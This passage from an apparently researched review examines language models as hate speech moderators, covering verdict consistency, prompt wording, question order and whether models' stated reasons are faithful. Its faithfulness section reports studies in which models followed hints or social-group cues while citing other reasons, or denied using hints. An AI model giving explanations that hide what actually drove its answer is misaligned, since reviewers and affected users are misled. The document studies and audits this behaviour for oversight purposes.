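But a score can stay steady while individual verdicts change, as happened with some models when Paschalides and colleagues added definitions to their prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined individual judgements by models that evaluate other models' output. At temperature 1, the same model's repeated judgements agreed 86% of the time. The two studies' figures may differ because of the temperature, the task or the measure, so neither is a good estimate for hate speech.

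The closest evidence on hate speech is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions* (Santos, 2026). Santos asked Llama 3 8B for a one-token direct verdict on all 3,728 HateCheck sentences. The prompt contained either no definition, two articles of Bulgarian criminal law, or Reddit's rule against hate. Santos ran the model once per sentence with each prompt, recorded the probabilities of the two answers, and drew 50 random verdicts from them. For a one-token answer, this is a reasonable way to estimate the results of rerunning the model with sampling.

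| Definition in the prompt | Average agreement between two simulated runs | Sentences with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | About 157 |
| Reddit's rule | 0.952 | About 179 |
| Bulgarian law | 0.934 | About 246 |

Both definitions lowered consistency by a statistically significant amount, though the effect of Reddit's rule was small. Santos suggests that the Bulgarian law conflicted more with what the model had already learned about hate speech. This is plausible because the first of the two articles covers race, nationality and ethnic origin, while HateCheck also has sentences about groups such as women and gay people. A model that partly follows the law and partly its training would split its probability between the two answers.

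The thesis's figures for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, don't fit its figures for agreement. An average agreement of 0.958 allows an average entropy of at most about 0.10, but the thesis reports 0.59, which would correspond to two runs agreeing only about 60% of the time. In an early setup that processed one sentence at a time, Santos found that real reruns agreed 98.2% of the time when they should have been identical. Server load can't explain this, because each sentence ran alone. Sampling may still have been on. One of the two answers had a score of minus infinity for 94% of the sentences, which can happen when software discards unlikely tokens before a random draw. Processing the sentences in batches of 32 removed the problem.

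Santos tested only one small model from 2024, in a compressed version, and always asked for a direct verdict. The result is a warning about adding definitions, as factor-by-factor prompts do, but it doesn't show whether separate answers for each component would be more or less consistent.

### Rewordings

When a moderator rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, the verdicts should stay the same. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Policy-as-Prompt* on 2,115 real playlist requests from users of a music platform. GPT-4o-mini assigned each request to a category, and the reported categories included hate, self-harm and sexual content. The researchers gave the model several rephrasings of the same written policy and averaged accuracy over five runs for each version.

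A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate (0.789 and 0.790), but they labeled some of the same requests differently, and their accuracy differed within individual categories. Palla and colleagues call this *predictive multiplicity*.

Two prompts can be equally accurate and still disagree on many texts. If each is right on 790 of 1,000 texts, they may make the same 210 mistakes, or they may make entirely different ones and disagree on 420 texts. Some labels could also change when the same prompt is run again, so a researcher has to know how often that happens to measure the effect of a rewording.

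Rewording the prompt can change the answer under both methods. Accuracy on HateCheck fell by almost 13 points when Goldzycher and Schneider's direct claim changed from "That contains hate speech" to "That is hateful". A factor-by-factor prompt has more questions, and under an AND rule, poor wording in any one of them can change the verdict. But a narrow question, such as whether the text names a religious group, may leave less room for interpretation. No experiment seems to have reworded both kinds of prompt on the same hate speech texts.

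Palla and colleagues recommend testing several plausible versions of a prompt before using one, and recording every change, including changes in formatting. Such a record would help a platform explain why a post that was acceptable last month now violates its policy.

### Reordered questions

The questions in a factor-by-factor prompt also come in an order. Sachdeva and Boudol examined its effect in *Rating the Raters* (August 2026), using the survey behind the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. Its ten items cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends the group, and finally whether it contains hate speech. Most have five possible answers. Nine models answered all ten items about each comment in one response.

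The analysis uses Rasch measurement, which separates the qualities of the comment from the habits of the rater. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is:

log(probability of the more hateful answer / probability of the less hateful one) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the item, α is the rater's *severity*, and τ is the threshold between the two answers. The name "severity" is confusing because a rater with a high α is less likely to choose the more hateful answer.

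Sachdeva and Boudol then reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first. Severity rose for most models, meaning they rated texts as less hateful. The change was significant for the four models with the lowest scores on a general index of capability: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two answers fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax and 1.84 for GPT-OSS. For GPT-OSS, a 50–50 choice would become about 35–65.

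The published prompts show that the reversal was only partial. The items on attacking or defending and on hate speech stayed at the end in both versions, so the experiment didn't test whether an overall verdict changes when it comes before the component questions. The reversed prompt also dropped an example from the dehumanisation item. Both prompts asked for answers in the original order, starting with sentiment. If the models followed that format, they gave their visible answers in the same order both times, and were affected by the order in which they read the questions.

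The question-order test used 70 comments, with one response per comment at a default temperature of 1. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that variation between reruns would probably not make their estimates much less certain because they used up to 5,990 comments, but they used that larger set in other parts of the study. Even so, the combined evidence for an order effect across the nine models is strong, and reversing the order of the questions once changed some models' answers substantially.

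Asking about each item in a separate prompt removes order effects. Sachdeva and Boudol tried this with eight of the models, and for six of them severity changed by at most 0.18. MiniMax's severity fell by 0.63, so its odds of choosing the more hateful answer almost doubled. Because separate prompts can change how strict a model is, a designer who switches between formats should check the results again.

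### Agreement between models

A platform that uses only one model still has reason to care whether other models agree with it, since that model may be retired. *BELLS-O*, for example, could not include Grok 4.1 Fast in its repeated runs because xAI had retired it. If a post is removed today and appealed next year, a different model may review the appeal.

Switching models can change more answers than rerunning the same one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, different models agreed 76% of the time, while reruns of one model agreed 86% of the time. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that moderation labels were highly consistent between models, but that each pair of models differed in its own systematic way. Of the posts that Gemma 4 labelled as intolerance or threats, Gemini 3.5 labelled many as merely rude and a few as safe. Majority voting over reruns can't correct these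 differences, because each model repeats its own tendency.

One might expect models to agree more on narrow questions than on a broad one. Sachdeva and Boudol's data don't bear this out. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, for people and for the nine models. The last column is the average Cohen's kappa between a model and the median human answer, in a version that penalises large differences more heavily:

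| Survey item | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Models and the median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech overall | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Respect was the only one of the ten items on which the models agreed more than they did on the overall question. The comparison is imperfect because the overall question offered three answers instead of five and came after all the others, so it wasn't a direct verdict. Still, the result suggests that splitting a definition into items doesn't necessarily make models agree more, especially on the most serious kinds of conduct.

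Models and people also agreed least on the overall question. All nine models gave more hateful ratings than the median human rater, and they applied the hate speech label especially freely. They applied the items on severe conduct more literally than people did. For example, 75% of the human raters classed a comment describing violence against disabled people as a call for genocide, compared with 11% of the models. The models therefore agreed with one another partly because they shared a tendency that people lacked.

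### Checklists for grading other texts

Research on automatic grading offers the best evidence that component questions improve consistency. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had 12 models assess summaries and chatbot replies by answering yes/no questions, such as whether every word was spelled correctly, instead of rating a quality such as fluency from 1 to 5. The grade was the share of "yes" answers. Average agreement between the models rose by 0.45.

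*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a similar gain in the grading of answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The correlation between different models' scores was 0.35 when they scored answers along a few abstract dimensions, and rose to 0.82 when they used a checklist that the researchers had fixed in advance for each question. The paper's explanation is that the checklist made every model judge the same criteria, while each had interpreted the abstract dimensions differently. The reported gain is only in agreement between models, with no comparison to human experts.

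These are large gains, but they don't carry over easily to hate speech. Both studies replaced a vague numerical scale, while a direct verdict is already a yes/no answer. CheckEval also averages the answers. If 15 of 20 answers are "yes" and one of them changes to "no", the grade drops from 0.75 to 0.70. Under an AND rule, the same change can turn "hate" into "non-hate". A learned rule or a count of factors could make one changed answer matter less, but neither works for the elements of a criminal offence, which must all be met. Both results also concern agreement between models. Lee and colleagues ran each model once, at temperature zero, so CheckEval provides no evidence on whether a model gives the same answer when rerun.

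*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) did use reruns, but to decide which items would get a checklist. Each of eight models judged every item ten times without a checklist, writing out a reason before each judgement. The researchers then applied a checklist only to the items on which a model's ten judgements had disagreed by more than a set amount. The model answered each question on the checklist and then gave its own overall judgement, much like a model that rules on each factor and weighs them itself.

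This selective use made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type when the models picked the better of two responses, but in none of the 48 when they scored a single response, which is closer to judging a single post. Furuhashi and colleagues measured agreement with human judgements and did not report whether the checklists made the models' answers more repeatable.

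A moderator could use the same procedure to save money, by asking for a direct verdict several times and asking component questions only when the verdicts differ. The texts that get differing verdicts are mostly borderline. If a text is borderline because the model's answers vary on every element, an AND rule will make the verdict even less consistent. The procedure would work better when the direct verdict varies even though one element is clearly missing, as in a violent rant against an unprotected group.

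## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A model can return the same verdict with the same reasons on every run even if the reasons had no influence on the verdict, in which case they are unfaithful. When a verdict comes with component answers, there are three separate questions to ask:

- Does the verdict follow from the component answers?
- Do the component answers cause the verdict?
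- Does the evidence cited for each component answer cause that answer?

Suppose a model writes that a post targets Muslims, that the word "vermin" makes it abusive, and that it is therefore hate speech. The verdict follows from the two answers under the HateCheck rule. But if the model would also have returned "hate" for a post that called tax inspectors vermin, its answer about the target did not cause the verdict. And if it would have found the post abusive without the word "vermin", merely because the post mentions Muslims, the quoted word did not cause its answer about abuse.

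A model's stated reasons can be faithful even when its verdicts are wrong. A model that flags every mention of Muslims and gives that as its reason is faithful, but it is a poor moderator because it also flags posts that aren't hateful.

### What a combination rule guarantees

When a program applies a combination rule to the component answers, those answers alone determine the verdict. Girón and colleagues can therefore claim full traceability from checklist answers to verdict, and von Cossel can say that a reviewer will find the leaf that went wrong. Both claims are correct, but the rule doesn't show why the model gave each component answer.

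Even when a rule determines the verdict, some of the answers may not affect it. A decision tree uses only the questions on one path. In Girón and colleagues' tree, the comment about women passed through five questions, so the model's other five answers made no difference, and a notice that listed all ten as reasons would misdescribe the decision. Similarly, if a post lacks two elements required by an AND rule, changing only one "no" to "yes" leaves the verdict at "non-hate".

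A single response with both rulings and a conclusion guarantees none of the three. Even if the two agree, the model may have written the rulings to suit a conclusion it was going to reach anyway. A program can discard the model's conclusion and apply a rule to the rulings instead, but only if the definition includes such a rule, and the Rabat test mostly doesn't.

### Reverse influence

Factor-by-factor prompting assumes that the component answers lead to the verdict. In *reverse influence*, an overall impression of the text shapes each component answer instead. For example, a vicious rant against estate agents might get a "yes" to the question about a protected target because the whole post resembles hate speech. The rule then returns "hate". The record lists two separate findings, but one impression produced both, so the result is in effect a direct verdict.

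Psychologists call this pattern in human raters the *halo effect*. For example, a teacher who likes an essay's style may also overrate its argument. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automatic graders, justifies having models judge one criterion at a time by citing research on the halo effect in people, dating back to 1920, and on related effects in language models.

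The prompt can make reverse influence easier by revealing the purpose of the questions, as Girón and colleagues' system message does, or by showing which answers lead to "hate", as the combination rule in Paschalides and colleagues' prompts does. Separate calls don't prevent reverse influence, because every call still contains the whole post, which creates the impression.

A correlation between component answers doesn't prove reverse influence, because the components often occur together. Most posts that dehumanise someone also target a group. Essay grading has the same difficulty, since good writers tend to be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measured halo, the correlation that remained between scores for different traits after correcting for real differences. Across 12 models it averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two sets of essays that people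 had scored with the same instrument, the models showed less halo than the human raters. The models' median was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

Those figures come from essays and may not hold for hate speech, where a slur can create a much stronger first impression than a clumsy paragraph does in an essay. Sachdeva and Boudol's comparison of joint and separate prompts is the closest test on hate speech, but it measured whether the format changed a model's strictness, not whether one answer influenced another.

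### Four tests on one post

The invented post "Estate agents are greedy little liars, every last one of them", which resembles HateCheck's test cases, can illustrate how to test each kind of faithfulness. Suppose a model returns, in one response, "Target: estate agents, not protected. Abuse: yes, 'greedy little liars'. Verdict: non-hate."

| Test | What the tester does | Result if the reasons are faithful | Warning sign |
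|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the verdict | Applies the HateCheck rule to "no" and "yes" | Non-hate, as the model concluded | The model concluded "hate" |
| Change one answer | Replaces "not protected" with "protected" and has the model write the verdict again | Hate | Still non-hate |
| Edit the text | Replaces "Estate agents" with "Muslims" | Target becomes "yes", abuse stays "yes", verdict becomes "hate" | The target answer doesn't change, or the abuse answer does |
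| Ask alone, then together | Asks about abuse in its own call, then alongside the target question | "Yes" both times | "Yes" alone, "no" together |

Recomputing the verdict from the answers shows whether it follows from them, and changing an answer shows whether the verdict depends on it. If a program applies the rule, the system always passes both tests, so only the other two tests are informative.

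The way to test the cited evidence is to edit the text. For example, a tester could replace "greedy little liars" with "patient little helpers". The abuse answer should then change to "no", but the verdict should stay "non-hate" because the target was never a protected group. A tester who checked only the verdict would wrongly conclude that the quoted words had no effect.

Asking a question alone and then together with others shows whether the other questions influence the answer, but it can't rule out an influence from the post as a whole. To test for that, the tester could hide the target, ask whether "[GROUP] are greedy little liars" is abusive, and compare the answer with the answer for the full post.

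A changed answer may also be ordinary variation between runs, so any of these tests needs a baseline. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* obtained one by resending a random 10% of its whole-rubric requests unchanged.

An unchanged verdict can have more than one explanation. When the tester replaces an answer with a false one, a capable model may notice that estate agents are not a protected group and return "non-hate" for a good reason. In a related test, Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered a model's reasoning and treated an unchanged final answer as a sign that the reasoning came after the fact. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions that interpretation, because a model that can already answer correctly without written reasoning won't change its answer when that reasoning is altered. GPT-6 Sol classifies nearly all of HateCheck correctly with a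 direct verdict, so the test would reveal very little on those sentences.

### Results carried over from other tasks

The best-known experiments on faithfulness used general questions, not hate speech. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a bias to the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "A"; in another, the user suggested an answer. Models often followed the bias but gave other reasons for their answers. Some answers were also based on stereotypes that the reasoning didn't mention.

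In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful. They gave one Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. The model either reasoned freely, wrote and answered subquestions in one response, or answered each subquestion in a separate call and then combined the answers.

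| | Free reasoning | Subquestions in one response | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Final answers that changed after an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering each subquestion in a separate call scored best on all three measures of faithfulness, but it lowered accuracy by about four points compared with free reasoning. When the model answered the subquestions in one response, its final answer depended more on the written steps than in free reasoning, but a user's suggestion misled it more easily. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the suggestion in the samples they read. A moderation prompt that reports how many users flagged a post could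 mislead the model in a similar way.

The result describes a 2023 model rather than current ones, and it applies only partly to hate speech. One of the questions was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. A model can answer "When was The Shins formed?" without seeing the original question or any hint that came with it. But it has to see a post to decide whether the post is abusive, so separate calls can keep out a user's suggestion but not a slur, a group's name or anything else in the text that might bias the answer. The experiment also didn't test a fixed rule for combining answers, because the model combined them itself.

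Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured whether models cite the parts of a question that influence them. Their method has a language model edit one *concept* in a question, such as a person's income, and leave everything else alone. For each concept they calculate two quantities:

- *Causal effect:* how far the distribution of the model's answers moves when the concept changes. They measure this by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical.
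- *Implied effect:* the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between how much a concept affects the verdict and how often explanations cite it. It is high if explanations often cite the concepts that matter and rarely cite those that don't.

They tried this on 30 questions adapted from Turpin and colleagues' test of social bias, with 50 responses to each. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and explained that what the men were doing was ambiguous:

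| Concept | Causal effect | Cited in explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often named the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore contributed greatly to its refusals, although its explanations never included this reason. Matton and colleagues attribute such refusals to safety training. Over all 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the intervals are so wide that the ranking is uncertain.

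The method would suit component answers well, because targets, insults and quotations are concepts an editor can change. Safety training makes models cautious about named social groups, so in moderation a group's name could affect the answer about abuse while the stated reason cites only the insult.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found the same problem in newer models that reason at length before answering. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answers of 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hint only in their preliminary reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in their visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the remaining cases they acknowledged it in both, so a reader who saw only the visible answers would have learned of the hint about a third of the time. *Can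 We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which models denied that a prompt contained a hint they had evidently used.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. An explanation can be accurate but incomplete. In a component answer, though, leaving out the deciding factor can be a serious problem. For example, if a group's name decided whether the model found an insult abusive, a justification that quotes only the insult will mislead a reviewer.

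### Results on hate speech and toxicity

In the most relevant experiment, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) changed only the protected group named in each sentence. It used 421 HateCheck templates, each with versions for seven groups. Four models returned a verdict, a confidence score and a reason for each sentence. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences) above 0.95.

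Changing only the group in a hateful template sometimes changed the verdict. This happened for 0.9% of the templates with MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the lowest rate, and 10.5% with Hy4 Preview, the highest. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

The stated reasons changed too. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as aversion to a group. Its reasons differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. Both sentences contain "like you", so those words alone can't explain the different verdicts.

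The model may have reached "non-hate" first and then produced a reason to fit. Or it may have read "women like you" as being about one person and "trans people like you" as being about a group, in which case the reason was faithful but the model read similar phrases inconsistently. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities, and Wang and Song treat the reasons as material for an audit, not as causal explanations. Some swaps also change more than the group. "That woman" is the ordinary way to refer to a female stranger, while "that Muslim" draws attention to the person's religion, so a model might have some grounds for treating a threat against "that woman" differently.

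Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap for women slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant for either Hy4 or DeepSeek. The definition had a clearer effect on sentences about immigrants, whom it doesn't list. Hy4 missed 13 that it had previously caught, and explained that the definition doesn't include immigrants. This reason looks faithful, because adding the definition was the only change to the prompt. The same model can therefore give one reason that is supported by testing and another that isn't, even though both are equally believable to a reader.

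Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, tested the quoted evidence instead. They asked seven models for a verdict and an explanation, masked the words that the explanation quoted, and measured how far the probability of "hate" moved. For a verdict of hate, the score is the size of that movement. For non-hate it is one minus the movement, since harmless text should contain nothing that drives the verdict. These are the averages on HateCheck:

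| Model | Accuracy | Quotation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.927 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.813 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.853 | 0.156 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.851 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.838 | 0.554 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.832 | 0.632 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.704 | 0.096 |

Mistral 7B was slightly more accurate than Qwen 7B, but the words it quoted seemed to matter far less to its verdicts, so an accurate model can evidently cite poor evidence. The scores need some caution because an explanation that quotes nothing or the entire text gets zero, and HateCheck's sentences are short enough for a model to quote in full. Masking one slur may also leave a sentence that is still plainly hateful, in which case the verdict should not change. The test measures only how the evidence affects the verdict. To test a component answer, a researcher would have to mask the words cited for it and ask the component question again.

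One of Hu and Lee's examples shows that a high score for an explanation doesn't prove the verdict is correct. The post reads "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." The model quoted "white trash", identified white people as the target and returned "hate". Its explanation got the maximum score on every measure, although the dataset labels the post non-hateful and the post was evidently written to condemn the Klan.

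Another test is to ask a model whether its stated reasons are enough to justify its verdict. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used this test with three Llama models and Ministral 8B on five datasets of toxic text, including HateXplain. Each model classified a text as toxic or not and listed its reasons. The researchers then showed it the list and asked whether it needed further reasons to justify the decision. Llama 70B answered that its list was enough for over 90% of the texts. Llama 8B gave that answer for 40–60% of them, but added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral gave it only three times in the whole experiment.

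Mothilal and colleagues also presented the reasons for a toxic verdict one at a time and asked the models whether each was sufficient. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 8B averaged 0.36 and Llama 70B about 0.10. They count this as a failure because any single toxic feature makes a text toxic. This OR rule holds for toxicity, but not for most definitions of hate speech. Under an AND rule, abuse is not sufficient without a protected target, so a model that called it insufficient would be right. One missing element can justify only a verdict of "non-hate". The experiment also tests only whether a model's answers are consistent when it is prompted again. A model could call its reasons sufficient every time and still have reached its verdict in some other way.

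### Component answers in review and appeal

Component answers are useful to a reviewer even if their faithfulness is unknown, because they make a decision easier to challenge. A user whose post is removed with only the label "hate" has no specific reason to dispute. If the record lists estate agents as a protected group, the user can point to the mistake and a reviewer can quickly check it against the policy. Hu and Lee cite a 2024 study by Calabrese and colleagues in which structured explanations helped moderators work faster without making them less accurate. A platform could also track which component answers its reviewers overturn most often and rewrite the questions that produced them.

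A reviewer may approve a reason just because it sounds right. *Explain the Flag* (2026), a study of explanations for hate speech verdicts in English, French and Greek, found that people rated the content of explanations lower when the verdict was wrong, though the writing could still be fluent. Some explanations also exaggerated how toxic a text was.

In Hu and Lee's human evaluation, when a model's verdict conflicted with the dataset's label, annotators preferred the model's verdict 75% of the time if its explanation had scored above 0.5, and the label 77% of the time if it hadn't. Hu and Lee take this as evidence that good explanations help identify doubtful labels. But the annotators read the explanation before judging the text, so a well-constructed one may also have persuaded them. A platform can reduce this risk by having reviewers answer the component questions before they see the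 model's answers.

Reading each case on its own will also miss unequal treatment. If a woman reports "I really can't stand women like you" and the platform replies that the post expresses dislike of one individual, a reviewer could find that reasonable. The problem appears only when someone compares the verdict with the one for the same sentence about another group. Auditors therefore need to run edited versions of posts through the system, since appeals alone won't reveal the pattern.

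An unfaithful explanation can still contain a sound justification for a sanction. Courts don't investigate what went on in a judge's mind. They ask whether the written reasons are true and whether they justify the result under the law, and a platform could treat a model's reasons in the same way. But somebody would first have to check that the model's answer to each component question is true of the post, and agreement between verdicts and labels doesn't show that. Paschalides and colleagues' datasets, for example, have no labels for the questions about targeting, abuse and intent, so even a correct verdict there could rest on a wrong answer.

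A sanction notice should therefore state what a human reviewer found on each required element and quote the words in the post that support each finding. The model's answers can go in the case file, marked as preliminary, with the exact questions and the rule. If the user appeals, the next reviewer can see where the model and the first reviewer disagreed.
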